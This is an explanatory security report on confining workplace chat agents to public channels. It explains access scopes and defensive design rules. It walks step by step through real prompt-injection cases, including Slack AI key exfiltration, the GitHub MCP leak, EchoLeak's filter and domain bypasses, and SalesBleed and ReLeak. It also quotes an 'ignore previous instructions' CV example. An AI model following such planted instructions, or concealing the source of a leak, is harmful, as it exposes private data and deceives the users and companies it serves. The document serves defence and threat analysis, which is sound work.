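# Should AI agents be confined to public channels? Access scope as a security boundary for workplace agents

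## What does it mean to confine an agent to public channels?

A workplace agent is an AI system that works inside a company's chat application and carries out tasks for its users. It is built around a large language model, a program that produces text by predicting what comes next. Other software gives the model tools, such as search, file access or posting a message, and the model chooses which to use and in what order. This choice distinguishes an agent from older chat bots, which return fixed replies to fixed commands.

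Chat applications such as Slack divide a company's conversations into channels. Public channels are open to every member of the organisation, while private channels are open only to people whom an existing member has added. Confining an agent to public channels means letting it read those channels but not private channels, direct messages or restricted documents. The argument for this restriction is based on the fact that an agent can reveal only what it can read.

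### How an agent answers a request

Claude Tag, which the AI company Anthropic released for Slack in June 2026, is a typical workplace agent. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Tag* (2026) explains that an organisation gives it access to selected channels and connects it to tools and data. Anyone in those channels can then assign it work by typing its name.

Anthropic's *How Claude Tag works* follows one request from start to finish. In #launch-week, a channel with 19 members, Jordan tags the agent and asks what is still open in the launch preparations. A session starts in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment that exists only for that thread. The agent reads 14 open threads, checks them against a launch plan in Drive, lists who each item is waiting on and drafts a summary. Partway through, a colleague named Sam asks in the thread for last week's vendor quotes as well. The agent acts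 on Sam's request without anyone tagging it again, then posts the finished status report in the thread.

The model cannot read Slack or Drive directly. Software fetches the relevant messages and documents and adds them to the model's context, the text the model works from. Slack built its first AI features this way. To summarise a channel, its software sends the model a prompt containing the messages and instructions for summarising them. An agent repeats this step: when the model outputs a request to run a tool, the software runs it and adds the result to the context, and the model continues until it produces a reply.

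By the end of Jordan's request, the context contains Jordan's question, Sam's addition, 14 threads by colleagues and a document from another system. It can also include messages from public channels Claude Tag hasn't been added to, because its search covers those channels just as any member's would.

### Why the model cannot reliably separate instructions from data

Only some of that text comes from people whose requests the agent should carry out. The rest is material to read, and some of it may be untrusted content, which is any text an attacker could have written or altered, such as a web page, an incoming email, or a message from a customer. A prompt injection is text that an attacker places in this content and that the model follows as if it were an instruction from its user.

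In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C gives the example of a recruiter's system that uses a model to score CVs. A candidate hides a line in their CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve them for interview. The recruiter's software supplies the CV as data, but the model follows the hidden line as a command.

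Prompt injection resembles SQL injection, in which an attacker types database code into a web form and the database runs it. Parameterised queries fix SQL injection completely by sending the code and the user's input to the database separately, so that the database can never run the input as code. David C argues that language models have no place for such a fix, because a model processes everything in its context the same way, by predicting the next token, or fragment of text. He concludes that prompt injection may never be fully preventable in the way SQL injection is.

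Developers label the parts of the context to separate the user's words from other text, such as tool output, and train the model to give the user's words more authority. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) tested how much these labels affect the model's internal activations. They wrapped identical passages of ordinary web text in each of five labels and trained simple classifiers to identify the label from the activations. Since only the labels varied, the classifiers could have learned only the labels' effect. Yet when the researchers ran them on real conversations with the labels removed, the results barely changed. When label and style disagreed, the activations followed the style, and text that sounded like a user was classified mostly as user text even when it was labeled as tool output.

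Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent send data to an outsider, the attacks succeeded 2 percent of the time when the classifiers measured the least confusion and 70 percent of the time when they measured the most. Ye and colleagues' experiments included OpenAI's GPT-5 family, which newer models have since overtaken, so the percentages are a poor guide to current products. The mechanism is a more durable finding, and it is consistent with other research. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) concludes that delimiters and labels are useful engineering but not a hard security boundary. Ariel Fogel of the security organisation OWASP still called prompt injection an "unresolved problem" at the Infosecurity Europe trade event in June 2026 (Poireault, 2026, *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*).

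Planted text also does not have to look like a command. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reproduces an email that outside researchers used against ChatGPT in 2025. It reads like a routine follow-up about a restructuring, mentions in passing that the reader's assistant has full authorisation to process employee profiles, and asks for an employee's name and address to be sent to a "compliance validation system". In testing it worked half the time. A filter that looks for suspicious phrases would find little to flag in such an email. OpenAI recommends designing the system so that a successful manipulation can do only limited harm.

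David C gives the same advice and suggests estimating the harm by assuming that the attacker has direct access to any tools the model can use. An agent's access scope, the set of sources it may read and tools it may use in a given place, then determines how bad the worst case is. Restricting the agent to public channels is one way to shrink that set.

### Three meanings of "public"

Slack defines a public channel as one that members of a workspace, the company's own area in Slack, can find, view and join. This is much narrower than "public" on the web, which means open to anyone with an internet connection. People also call a reply "public" when everyone in the channel can see it, not just the asker. In this sense, an agent can answer publicly inside a private channel of four people.

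The difference affects the audience, meaning everyone who can read what the agent writes in a given place. Jordan's #launch-week has 19 members, but if it is a public channel in a company of 10,000, the audience for the agent's summary is 10,000, since anyone at the company can open the channel or come across the summary in search.

People can join a private channel only if an existing member adds them, and only members can find its messages and files in search. Direct messages are conversations between two or more named people. Slack also has two arrangements that complicate these categories.

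The first is the guest account, which companies give to contractors, interns or clients. Unlike members, guests cannot browse public channels. Slack limits a single-channel guest to one channel and a multi-channel guest to a specified set. Only the workspace's owners and administrators can admit a guest to a public channel. A guest can therefore be in a channel that employees think of as internal.

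The second is Slack Connect, which lets up to 250 organisations share one channel. All of them can read the channel's history and whatever a bot posts there. Each company chooses its own setting, so the same channel can be public at one company and private at another. In Slack's example of a magazine and its printer, any employee of the magazine can find and join the channel, but only invited staff at the printing company can. An agent at the magazine would find a public channel with another firm's employees in it.

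### What a restriction can limit

"The bot is only in public channels" could describe at least four different rules, and a company can adopt any of them without the others.

The most consequential limit is on what the agent can read. In this report, a public-only agent is one that can read public channels but not private channels, direct messages or restricted documents, wherever those documents are stored. A mixed-access agent can read public and private sources in the same session.

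Administrators can also switch Claude Tag off in particular channels and, on Anthropic's Enterprise plans, decide which members may invoke it. These settings limit who can give the agent work and where, but they don't change what it can access once it has started.

Slack also separates permission to post from permission to search or read. Its server for the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting models to outside tools, lets an agent search, read channels, upload files and send messages to any type of conversation, but sending messages requires the `chat:write` permission. Kemple's *Data & security best practices for agentic Slack apps* lists `chat:write` among the low-risk permissions that a company might always allow, while reading a channel's history should trigger a manual review. That ranking is reasonable for an app that posts build notifications, but it looks less safe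 for a mixed-access agent, whose posts can expose private material to a wider audience.

Confinement also depends on memory, because an agent that keeps notes between sessions can learn something in one place and repeat it in another after the original messages have left its context. Claude Tag shares what it learns in public channels across the workspace and keeps a separate store for each private channel. Without a rule like this, an agent banned from reading private channels could still use old notes from them elsewhere.

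A company that adopts one of these rules does not automatically get the others. For example, a company might allow people to call its agent only in public channels, while an administrator connects the agent to Drive so that it can find launch plans. The agent's account can also open a folder of vendor contracts that is otherwise open only to the legal team. A new employee joins #launch-week, asks what the company is paying for the venue, and gets an answer from the contract, even though the agent never entered a private channel. Anthropic's *Agent identity in Claude Tag* (2026) describes the same possibility with code, where a member who has no access to a repository can ask Claude to read it if the channel's settings give Claude access.

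### How Slack enforces a reading limit

Slack controls what an app can do through scopes, which are named permissions. An app starts with none. Until February 2026, a single scope, `search:read`, covered the search method that Slack offers to AI apps. Slack then replaced it with separate scopes for each kind of conversation, which makes a public-only agent easy to specify (Slack, 2026).

Every request an app makes carries a token, a credential that tells Slack who is asking. With a bot token the app acts as itself. With a user token, as Ussery (2026), in *Bot and user tokens explained*, puts it, Slack treats the action as if that person had performed it, and the channels that person can see become visible to the app. The two kinds of token do not qualify for the same searches, as Slack's *Using the Real-time Search API* sets out:

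| What the agent searches | Scope | Token | Who must agree |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Public channels | `search:read.public` | Bot or user | Administrator |
| Private channels | `search:read.private` | User only | Administrator and the user |
| Group direct messages | `search:read.mpim` | User only | Administrator and the user |
| Direct messages | `search:read.im` | User only | Administrator and the user |

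An administrator approves the app with a given set of scopes. Users can then give the app access to their own private conversations, but only the kinds the administrator has approved, and they can withdraw consent later. If an administrator installs an app with the public scope alone, no employee can widen its search. An app with only the file and public scopes can likewise reach only public files.

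Slack applies a second rule that depends on where the request comes from, in effect matching the results to the audience. When someone calls an app inside a public channel, the search returns results from public channels only, even if that person has consented to private search. A call from a private channel or group direct message returns results from that conversation and from the workspace's public channels. In a Slack Connect channel, the search covers only that channel.

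Slack's software enforces both rules outside the model, which makes the restriction firmer than any instruction in a prompt. An attacker's text may get the model to request a search of private channels, but the request still fails if the app lacks the scope.

This protection has limits, however. The search scopes cover only search. Reading a channel's full history requires separate scopes, `channels:history` for public channels and `groups:history` for private ones, so an agent that is denied private search but granted `groups:history` is not confined to public channels. The rule about where a call comes from applies only to calls made inside Slack; a service running elsewhere with a user token can search every kind of conversation the user has authorized. Slack's scopes also don't restrict access to Drive, GitHub or a customer database, so the contract in the earlier example would still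 reach the new employee.

### Whose permissions the agent uses

Slack's original AI features fetched only what the asker had permission to see and showed the answer only to the asker. A summary of a private channel therefore reached only someone who could already read that channel.

This arrangement fails in a shared channel. If the agent searches with Jordan's permissions and replies in #launch-week, everyone who can read the channel sees what Jordan was entitled to see. Anthropic also notes that agents now run scheduled tasks long after the person who set them up has logged off, and that several people may steer one task, making it unclear whether Jordan's or Sam's permissions should apply.

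Anthropic's approach is agent identity, in which the agent uses its own accounts, set up by an administrator, instead of those of the person making the request. Everyone in a channel then has the same access through the agent, and each system logs the agent's actions under its own name. However, the agent's permissions can exceed those of the person instructing it. Anthropic tells administrators they can set each channel's access to match that of its least-privileged member, which for a public channel would mean the newest person in the company.

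The two arrangements can coexist. In direct messages, Claude Tag uses the user's own account and connections, and Anthropic now also lets people allow it to use their personal connections for a task they give it in a channel. A public-only rule is possible under either arrangement, but it has to be set in the scopes and consents attached to users' tokens in one case and in the accounts the administrator creates for the agent in the other.

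### A boundary against what?

A company needs to know whether limiting an agent to reading public channels is a sound security boundary, and against which threats. An outsider might plant instructions to extract private data, a colleague might ask the agent for something they are not entitled to see, or the agent might accidentally repeat a confidential detail in a crowded channel. The limit might work well against all three and still do nothing about a password that someone pasted into a public channel last year, or about an agent with permission to delete files.

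Confining an agent to public channels also keeps it from helping with much of a company's work, which happens in private channels and restricted documents that it cannot read. Anthropic found in its own offices that each system it connected made the others more useful, and it reports that the teams getting the most from Claude gave it generous access from the start.

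## How can a message in a public channel expose private data?

A message in a public channel can expose private data if an AI system reads the message and the data together and follows an instruction in the message. The attacker who writes the message does not need access to the private data or knowledge of what it contains. In August 2024 the security company PromptArmor demonstrated this against Slack AI, an assistant that answers employees' questions from their company's Slack messages.

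### The Slack AI case

In PromptArmor's *Data Exfiltration from Slack AI via Indirect Prompt Injection*, a developer saves an API key (a password that one program uses to log in to another) in a private channel with no other members.

The attacker has an ordinary account in the same workspace but no access to that channel. They create a public channel and post a single message in it. The message names the service that the key unlocks, so a search for the key will also find the message. In the message, the attacker instructs the model to answer anyone who asks for the key with an error and a link for logging in again. The attacker doesn't know the key, so they put a dummy word in the link's web address and tell the model to replace it with the key.

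The attacker is the only member of the channel, and other people in the workspace see it only if they search for it. PromptArmor says people in large workspaces cannot keep track of the channels they belong to, let alone a single-member channel created by a stranger.

Later, the developer asks Slack AI for the key. Slack AI searches the developer's private channels and every public channel in the workspace, including those the developer has never joined. It finds the developer's note and the attacker's message, and Slack's software puts both into the model's context. The model follows the attacker's instruction and replies with the error and the link.

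A web address can contain data as well as a destination, which is how a search engine receives a user's search terms. The address in this link contains the key. When the developer clicks the link, their browser sends the full address to the attacker's server, and the attacker reads the key in the server's log.

### What Slack's permission checks missed

Slack's access rules worked as designed, since the developer was allowed to read both the private note and the public message, and only the developer saw the reply. Fetching only what the asker may see stops Slack AI from showing one employee another's secrets, but text written by one employee can still change what the model does with another's secrets.

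PromptArmor reported the problem to Slack on 14 August and followed up with videos and screenshots. On 19 August Slack replied that the evidence was insufficient. It wrote that the information in the first video came from a public channel, and that all members can search and view public channels whether or not they have joined them, which it called "intended behavior." This accurately described Slack's search, but PromptArmor's complaint was about what the model did after reading the attacker's message, not about the message being visible. The software developer Simon Willison quoted the reply as a sign that Slack did not yet understand the nature and severity of the problem (Willison (2024), in *Data Exfiltration from Slack AI via indirect prompt injection*).

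PromptArmor published its findings on 20 August, and Slack deployed a patch the same day. In a statement the next day, Slack (2024) said that someone with an account in the same workspace could, "under very limited and specific circumstances", phish users for certain data. It said it had no evidence of unauthorised access to customer data.

The attacker needed an account, and the victim had to ask a question that brought up the planted message and then click the link. Calling this phishing understates the attack, because phishing normally tricks people into typing in a secret, and here the link already contained it. PromptArmor demonstrated ordinary phishing as a separate attack, in which an employee asks for a summary of their manager's messages and receives a link to the attacker's site.

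The leak was also hard to trace. Slack AI cites the messages behind its answers, but in the API key demonstration it cited only the developer's private channel. The attacker's message didn't appear on the first page of search results either. In the phishing demonstration, Slack AI cited the attacker's channel, and PromptArmor concluded that the citations depended partly on chance. A victim who checked the sources might therefore have found nothing suspicious, which makes the lack of evidence of real attacks somewhat less reassuring.

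An attacker might not have needed an account. On 14 August, Slack AI began to draw on uploaded files as well as messages. PromptArmor warned that an employee could download a PDF containing an attacker's instructions in white text and upload it to Slack. PromptArmor had finished its testing before the change and did not try this. Slack's owner, Salesforce, did not respond when a reporter asked about the risk, according to SC Media's *Slack patches Slack AI issue that could have allowed insider phishing*.

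### An agent that publishes the data itself

The Slack AI leak required a person to click because Slack AI could only write an answer. An agent with more tools can leak data without a click. Invariant Labs, a Zurich company, demonstrated this in May 2025 on GitHub, where developers store code in repositories. Anyone can read a public repository, and any GitHub user can file an "issue" in it, such as a bug report.

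Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) describes a test in which researchers set up a GitHub account with a public repository for a Pac-Man game and several private repositories. They connected the account to Anthropic's Claude Desktop application through GitHub's server for the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Then they filed an issue in the public repository that contained planted instructions for the agent and, acting as the account's owner, asked Claude to look at the open issues.

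Claude read the planted issue and followed its instructions to read the private repositories. It then wrote what it found into a pull request (a proposed change to the code) in the public repository, where anyone, including the attacker, could read it. The pull request named private projects and disclosed the owner's salary and plans to move to South America.

By default, Claude Desktop asks the user to approve each tool call, so an attentive owner could have stopped the leak. However, Invariant Labs notes that many users choose "Always Allow" and stop checking. The model, Claude 4 Opus, was new at the time, and newer models have since replaced it. The sequence of tool calls depends less on the model, because reading an issue, opening a repository and creating a pull request are all legitimate actions for a coding agent, and the owner's account had permission for each of them.

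For that reason Invariant Labs argued that GitHub could not fix the problem on its server alone, and DevClass' *Researchers warn of prompt injection vulnerability in GitHub MCP* described it as having no obvious fix. The researchers recommended limiting an agent to one repository per session, which their own product enforces. An agent that has read an issue in the public repository then cannot open a private one.

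GitHub introduced a narrower safeguard that August. Its MCP server now scans tool calls involving public repositories for passwords, keys and other credentials (GitHub (2025)). This could catch an API key on its way into a public pull request, but it would not catch private details such as a salary or a plan to emigrate, because they are not credentials.

### How an image can leak data without a click

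If a reply contains an image, just viewing the reply can send private data out. The page gives the image's address, and the browser requests the image from that address as soon as the page appears. If the address contains a secret, the browser sends the secret to the server along with the request.

According to Zenity, a company that researches agent security, security researcher Johann Rehberger demonstrated this against Microsoft's Bing chatbot in June 2023. The best-known example is EchoLeak, an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, which answers questions using an employee's email and files. Researchers at Aim Labs built a working version in January 2025 and reported it to Microsoft.

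The attacker sends an email to an employee. Later the employee asks Copilot an ordinary work question, and Copilot retrieves the email along with internal material. As Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, explain, the attack then had to get past four obstacles:

- Microsoft ran incoming text through a classifier trained to spot prompt injections. Aim Labs phrased the email as a business request to the human recipient, and the classifier let it through.
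- Copilot's software removed outside links from answers. It looked for links with the address directly beside the link text and missed a format that puts the address at the end of the answer.
- A link would still have needed a click. The researchers had Copilot produce an image in the same format, which the chat window tried to load by itself.
- The browser would load images only from an approved list of domains. One of these belonged to a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch any address passed to it, so the request went to Microsoft, and Microsoft's server forwarded it to the attacker.

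The email also told Copilot not to mention the email in its answer. At most, the employee would have seen a broken image. Reddy and Gujral note that Copilot could not send emails on its own. This would have reassured anyone who judged the risk by Copilot's list of tools.

Microsoft fixed the EchoLeak flaw on its servers in May 2025, and Aim Labs published it on 11 June. Microsoft found no sign that anyone had exploited it, according to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*. Reddy and Gujral describe EchoLeak as the first known use of prompt injection to extract data from a production AI system. That claim holds at most for attacks that need no click, because PromptArmor had extracted a key from Slack AI ten months earlier. Willison (2025) also wrote in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* that he had already seen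 the link version in a dozen products.

### How a link preview can leak data

Chat applications can also leak data through link previews. When someone posts a link in Slack or Discord, the application's servers visit the address to fetch a title and picture, a process known as unfurling. If an attacker can get an agent to post a link with private data in the address, the preview request sends that data to the server the link points to, even if nobody clicks the link or sees the message (Willison, 2024, *The dangers of AI agents unfurling hyperlinks*).

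Anthropic's first Slack connector for MCP had this flaw, which is listed in the US government's vulnerability database as NVD's *CVE-2025-34072 Detail*. Anthropic had stopped maintaining the connector by the time Embrace The Red published its *Security Advisory*, which advised anyone still using it to apply a patch. The problem also occurs outside Slack. PromptArmor's *Data Exfil from Agents in Messaging Apps* tested the agent OpenClaw and found that it was exposed by default when people used it through Telegram.

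A Slack app can prevent this by setting `unfurl_links` and `unfurl_media` to false, which turns off previews for the messages it posts. But the app's developer has to know to do so. If previews are left on, `chat:write`, the permission to post, can also be used to send data out of the company.

Links, images and previews differ in what triggers the request and in how a company can block it:

| Way out | What sends the data | What has to happen | Usual defence |
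| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Link | The reader's browser | The reader clicks | Remove outside links from replies |
| Image | The reader's browser | The reply appears on screen | Load images only from approved domains |
| Link preview | The chat application's servers | The agent posts the link | Switch off previews for the agent's messages |

In all three, the agent only has to write text that other software will act on. It doesn't need a tool for contacting outside servers.

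### SalesBleed: from a web form to Slack

SalesBleed, which Zenity's researchers published on 24 September 2026, used both images and previews. It affected Agentforce, Salesforce's system for running agents on customer records. Many companies have a website form for potential customers, and Salesforce's standard Web-to-Lead feature turns each submission into a sales record, or lead. Anyone who fills in the form can therefore write text that an agent will later read.

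The planted instruction did nothing until an employee asked Agentforce to process the lead. The agent then treated the instruction as part of its task, looked up other customer records and put the results into an image address. Zenity's demonstration extracted company names, deal sizes and email addresses. The researchers stressed that the instruction could have requested anything the agent's query tool could reach (Poireault, 2026, *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk*). The lead also stayed in the database, so each new question about it could trigger the instruction again.

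Salesforce's Trusted URLs filter was supposed to remove links and images from unapproved domains, but it mishandled certain domain endings and character sequences, which let the researchers get an address past it. They sent the data through the domain name system (DNS), which computers use to find a server from its name. If the stolen data is part of the name, looking up the server is enough to deliver it. In some cases Agentforce told the employee that it had blocked the content after the data had left, according to Antipov (2026), in *Один вредоносный лид против всей CRM*.

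When the agent posted the address in Slack instead, Slack's preview service made the request. Zenity also found that Agentforce could reply in Slack threads without asking for confirmation or clearly showing who had prompted the message. So a stranger who filled in a web form could get a company's agent to post phishing messages to its employees.

Zenity reported the problems on 1 June. Salesforce fixed the filter on 18 August, and by 21 September Zenity had confirmed that the rest of the attack no longer worked. Sensitive actions in Slack now require the user's confirmation by default. Neither Poireault nor Antipov reports any use of SalesBleed outside Zenity's research.

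The web form was a known entry point by then. A year earlier, the security company Noma had demonstrated ForcedLeak, an attack in which a malicious lead could make Agentforce put email addresses into an image request (Willison, in *ForcedLeak*). Itay Ravia, head of Aim Labs, told The Hacker News (2025) that ForcedLeak was a variant of EchoLeak aimed at Salesforce.

### ReLeak: new features as new ways out

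Similarly, on 3 December 2026, after Microsoft had fixed EchoLeak, Cato AI Labs disclosed three more ways to extract data from Microsoft 365 Copilot without a click. *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) presents them as a follow-up to EchoLeak. The team was previously Aim Labs, part of Aim Security, which Cato Networks bought in September 2025.

Each attack again begins with an email, which the employee never has to open. Copilot finds it while answering an ordinary question, follows the instructions in it and gathers private information that the employee is allowed to see. The routes out, which Antipov (2026), in *Письмо даже не нужно открывать*, describes in detail, were different:

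- **Images.** Copilot put the data into an image address, and Microsoft's Bing servers passed the request on to the attacker. Earlier in 2026 an attack called SearchLeak had also used Bing, but it needed one click. Its targets included emails, meeting details and one-time login codes (Taler (2026), in *SearchLeak*).
- **Generated files.** Copilot created a Word, Excel, PowerPoint or PDF file containing a link that carried the data. Microsoft's servers followed the link while processing the file in the background. In tests, the data left between one and eight minutes after the conversation had ended, even if the employee never opened the file.
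- **Code.** Copilot can run Python code in a sandbox that, according to Microsoft's documentation, has no network traffic in or out. The researchers broke this isolation and sent the data straight to an outside server.

The second and third routes depend on features that go beyond answering questions. A company that had approved Copilot for summarising email might not have considered that a spreadsheet it generated could be used to send data to an attacker.

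Cato reported the flaws between 29 July and 20 August 2026. Microsoft fixed the code sandbox on 17 September, the generated files on 11 November and the image route on 15 November (Faisal, 2026, *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief*). Customers did not need to install anything. When it published, Cato knew of no affected customers or real attacks.

Cato's researchers directed AI agents to help with the search by writing test cases, analysing why Copilot had refused and adjusting the next attempt. Attackers can automate the same work, so the period when only researchers know about flaws like these may be shorter than it was in 2025.

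After the fixes for EchoLeak and ForcedLeak, outsiders could still put text in front of the model. Within about a year, researchers attacked both products again through the same entry point and got data out by a different route. Faisal quotes Cato's judgement that "too little progress has been made".

### Low in secrecy, low in trust

All of these systems were mixed-access agents except Slack AI, which was an assistant with the same mixture of sources. Each read private data in the same session as text that an attacker could write, and each had a way to get the data out. Willison calls this combination the "lethal trifecta". Zenity's researchers likewise said of SalesBleed that any agent like this "has the same three ingredients sitting in the same place".

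The researchers attacked test accounts or reported the flaws before publishing them, and none of the companies has named a victim. The cases therefore show that the attacks worked on widely used products, but not how often criminals have tried them. They also show that attackers are likely to start in places where they can write and the agent reads.

Companies usually classify their information by who may read it. By that measure a public channel looks like the safest source to give an agent, since everyone at the company can see its contents anyway. Prompt injection depends on who may write to a source, which is a separate matter:

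| System | Where the attacker wrote | Who could write there | Who could read it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Slack AI | A public channel | Members of the workspace | Members of the workspace |
| GitHub connector | An issue in a public repository | Any GitHub user | Anyone on the internet |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot | An email to an employee | Anyone with the employee's address | The employee |
| Salesforce Agentforce | A sales lead from a web form | Any visitor to the website | Staff with access to the records |

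In the Slack and GitHub cases, the attack came through the public source. That source held little secret information, but it was also less trustworthy because so many people could write to it. An agent that reads such a source may pick up instructions that affect how it handles everything else in its context.

The Copilot and Agentforce rows show that a private source can be just as untrustworthy as a public one. Colleagues can't read an employee's inbox, but strangers can add text to it by sending an email. A company that kept Copilot out of every public channel would still have been exposed to EchoLeak, because the planted text and the confidential files were both in private sources.

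In Slack, an agent that searches all public channels can read text from any employee, and from guests and other companies' staff in channels that admit them. If Jordan's launch agent could also read the finance team's private channel, a message in a forgotten public channel with one member could influence what the agent did with that team's figures.

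## Why would removing private access stop the leak?

If Jordan's launch agent cannot open the finance team's channel, the finance figures never enter its context, so the agent cannot put them in a reply, link or image address, even if an attacker controls the model. A planted message can still change what the agent does.

### Private data, untrusted content and a way out

*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) defines the trifecta as three capabilities: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. Removing any one of them stops the leak. An agent without access to private data has none to leak, an attacker cannot instruct an agent that reads no untrusted content, and an agent that cannot communicate externally cannot send out what it finds.

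Willison argued that people who combine tools themselves can stay safe only by avoiding the full combination. Vendors sell filters that they say catch 95 percent of attacks, which he considers a failing grade in web security.

Which capability to remove is a separate choice, and Willison usually recommends removing the last one, the agent's routes for sending data out. When OpenAI released Lockdown Mode, a ChatGPT setting that limits outgoing network requests, Willison (2026), in *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, called these routes by far the easiest part to restrict without making a system much less useful. This is a serious argument against a public-only rule, because an agent that can't send data out could keep reading private channels.

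In a chat application, however, the routes by which data can leave are hard to close. The attacks on Copilot and Agentforce used images, link previews, generated files and domain lookups, and the vendors had to find and fix each one. An agent in Slack also posts messages for other people to read, and a company cannot remove that route without making the agent useless. A colleague who wants the finance figures doesn't need a server to receive them if the agent will post them in a public channel.

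Untrusted content is no easier to remove, because hundreds of employees may be able to write in the channels the agent reads. The remaining option is to remove the agent's access to private data.

### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turned Willison's idea into a design rule. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, Meta recommends that an agent have no more than two of these properties in a session:

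- **A:** it processes untrustworthy inputs.
- **B:** it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it changes state or communicates externally.

Changing state means altering something outside the conversation, for example by editing a file or making a payment. Its inclusion makes the rule broader than the trifecta, which covers only the theft of data. If a task needs all three properties, Meta says the agent should not work autonomously, and a person or some other reliable check should supervise it. Meta gives an example of each permitted pair:

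| Pair | Example | How the design limits the missing property |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A and B | A travel assistant that searches the web and knows the user's private details | The user confirms bookings and payments, and the agent cannot visit web addresses it has constructed itself |
| A and C | A research assistant that browses the web and fills in forms | The browser runs in a sandbox without the user's existing sessions |
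| B and C | A coding agent that changes production systems | Software filters what the agent reads according to who wrote it |

A public-only agent has A and C, because it reads text that any colleague could have written and it posts messages.

Whether the agent lacks B depends on the attacker. Meta's diagram counts company secrets and source code as private data, and most companies' public channels contain plenty of both. A colleague can already read those channels, so against a colleague the agent has only A and C. Against an outsider who gets text into one of the channels, the agent has all three, so the company would need to supervise it or block it from sending data out. The restriction therefore protects private channels from everyone but leaves public channels exposed to outsiders.

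Meta's original diagram labelled all three pairs "safe". Willison (2025), in *Prompt injection*, praised the rule but objected to the label for A and C, because an agent that reads an attacker's text and can change things may do harm without any private data. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that B covers every sensitive system as well as private data. He explained that an agent without B can write only to places that don't matter to its user's security, such as a tight sandbox. Meta then changed the label to "lower risk".

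Ayzenberg's reply implies that if Jordan's agent can merge code or delete files in Drive, it has access to a sensitive system even if it never reads a private message. To keep the agent to the A and C pair, the company would have to limit its tools as well as what it reads.

Meta also says the rule does not protect against an agent's own mistakes, made-up answers or excessive privileges, or against the milder effects of prompt injection, such as false information in a reply. It adds that a design that follows the rule can still fail if, for instance, a user approves a warning without reading it. Meta describes the rule as a supplement to least privilege, the older principle of giving each program only the access it needs.

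### The audience rule

The Rule of Two treats data as either private or not. Inside a company, the same message can be closed to one colleague and open to another, so a more exact condition has to specify who may read it. *Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control* (Bhatt, Rajore and colleagues, 2025), a position paper from Microsoft, proposed that every intended recipient of a model's output must be entitled to read all the content that went into it. For a chat agent, this means a reply is permissible only if everyone in its audience may read every source used.

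To write this in symbols, let A be the audience, let s₁ to sₙ be the sources in the agent's context, and let R(s) be the set of people who may read source s. The reply is permissible if

A ⊆ R(s₁) ∩ R(s₂) ∩ … ∩ R(sₙ)

The sign ∩ means the people who are in both sets, and ⊆ means that everyone in the first set is also in the second. Every source in the context has to count as used, because nobody can tell from a reply which sources influenced it. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf et al., 2025) uses the same sets of authorised readers and combines them in the same way.

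Bhatt and colleagues use an example with two employees to show why the rule has to cover recipients as well as the person asking. Alice asks an assistant to draft a reply to an email from Bob. The assistant checks only Alice's permissions, so it may retrieve a document that Bob cannot open. Bob hid instructions in his email that tell the model to encode the document's contents in the draft while keeping the text normal-looking. Alice sends the draft and Bob decodes it. Bhatt and colleagues report that such attacks can succeed even when a person reviews both the email and the draft. Under the audience rule, the assistant could not have used the document, because Bob does not have permission to read it.

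#### A worked example

Suppose a company has 400 full members. Its lawyers have a private channel with 6 people, a project team has a private channel with 40, and two people belong to both. A mixed-access agent can read both private channels and all the public ones.

Suppose someone in a 40-member project channel asks whether the supplier has signed its contract. The agent searches the public channels and the private legal channel, then posts an answer that draws on both. All 400 members of the workspace may read the public messages, but only the six members of the legal channel may read the messages there, so only those six may read the answer. Two of them are in the project channel, so the agent has shown the answer to 38 people who were not entitled to see it.

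The next table gives the number of people who would see such a reply without being entitled to, for each combination of sources and each place the agent might post:

| Sources in the context | People who may read them all | Reply in the legal channel | Reply in the project channel | Reply in a public channel |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Public | 400 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Public and project | 40 | 4 | 0 | 360 |
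| Public and legal | 6 | 0 | 38 | 394 |
| Public, project and legal | 2 | 4 | 38 | 398 |

The agent cannot answer in any of these channels when its context contains all three kinds of source. It could send a direct message to the two people who belong to both private channels, but that helps little if neither of them asked the question.

A mixed-access agent can follow the audience rule, but software has to compare the sources with the audience for every reply. Slack's search does part of this when it limits a request made in a public channel to public results.

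A public-only agent always stays in the first row. Every source it reads is open to the full membership, M, so the condition is always A ⊆ M, which is true in any channel where all the readers are full members. The condition doesn't depend on what the reply contains. Even if the model misunderstands the question or follows an attacker's instructions exactly, its reply can't give a full member information from a source that was closed to them.

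The guarantee covers only people in M. A guest or a partner company's employee may be able to read the agent's reply but not the public channels it drew on. A link can also add a reader to the audience. In the Slack AI case, only the developer could see the reply, but the attacker's link added the attacker. If Slack AI had been limited to public channels, the link could have carried only messages that the attacker, as a member of the workspace, could already find by searching.

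#### What the rule costs

Bhatt and colleagues apply the same principle to fine-tuning, in which a company trains a model further on its own documents. If every employee is to use the model, the company can train it only on documents open to the whole organisation. The researchers warn that this could exclude much of the relevant material.

One method represents a company's permissions as a network that links each person to the documents they may read. It then searches the network for groups of people and documents in which every person may read every document. The more people such a group has to include, the fewer documents it can usually contain. Microsoft uses a version of this method in Copilot Tuning, a product that trains models on a customer's files.

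A public-only agent is at one end of this trade-off, since it serves all 400 people and reads only what all 400 may read. An agent that works only in the legal channel is near the other end. It can use the lawyers' shared files without breaking the audience rule, as long as it replies only to the lawyers.

### The confused deputy

The audience rule concerns who receives an answer, whereas an older problem in computer security concerns who asked for it. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes how a user of a shared computer destroyed its owner's billing records using a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can run.

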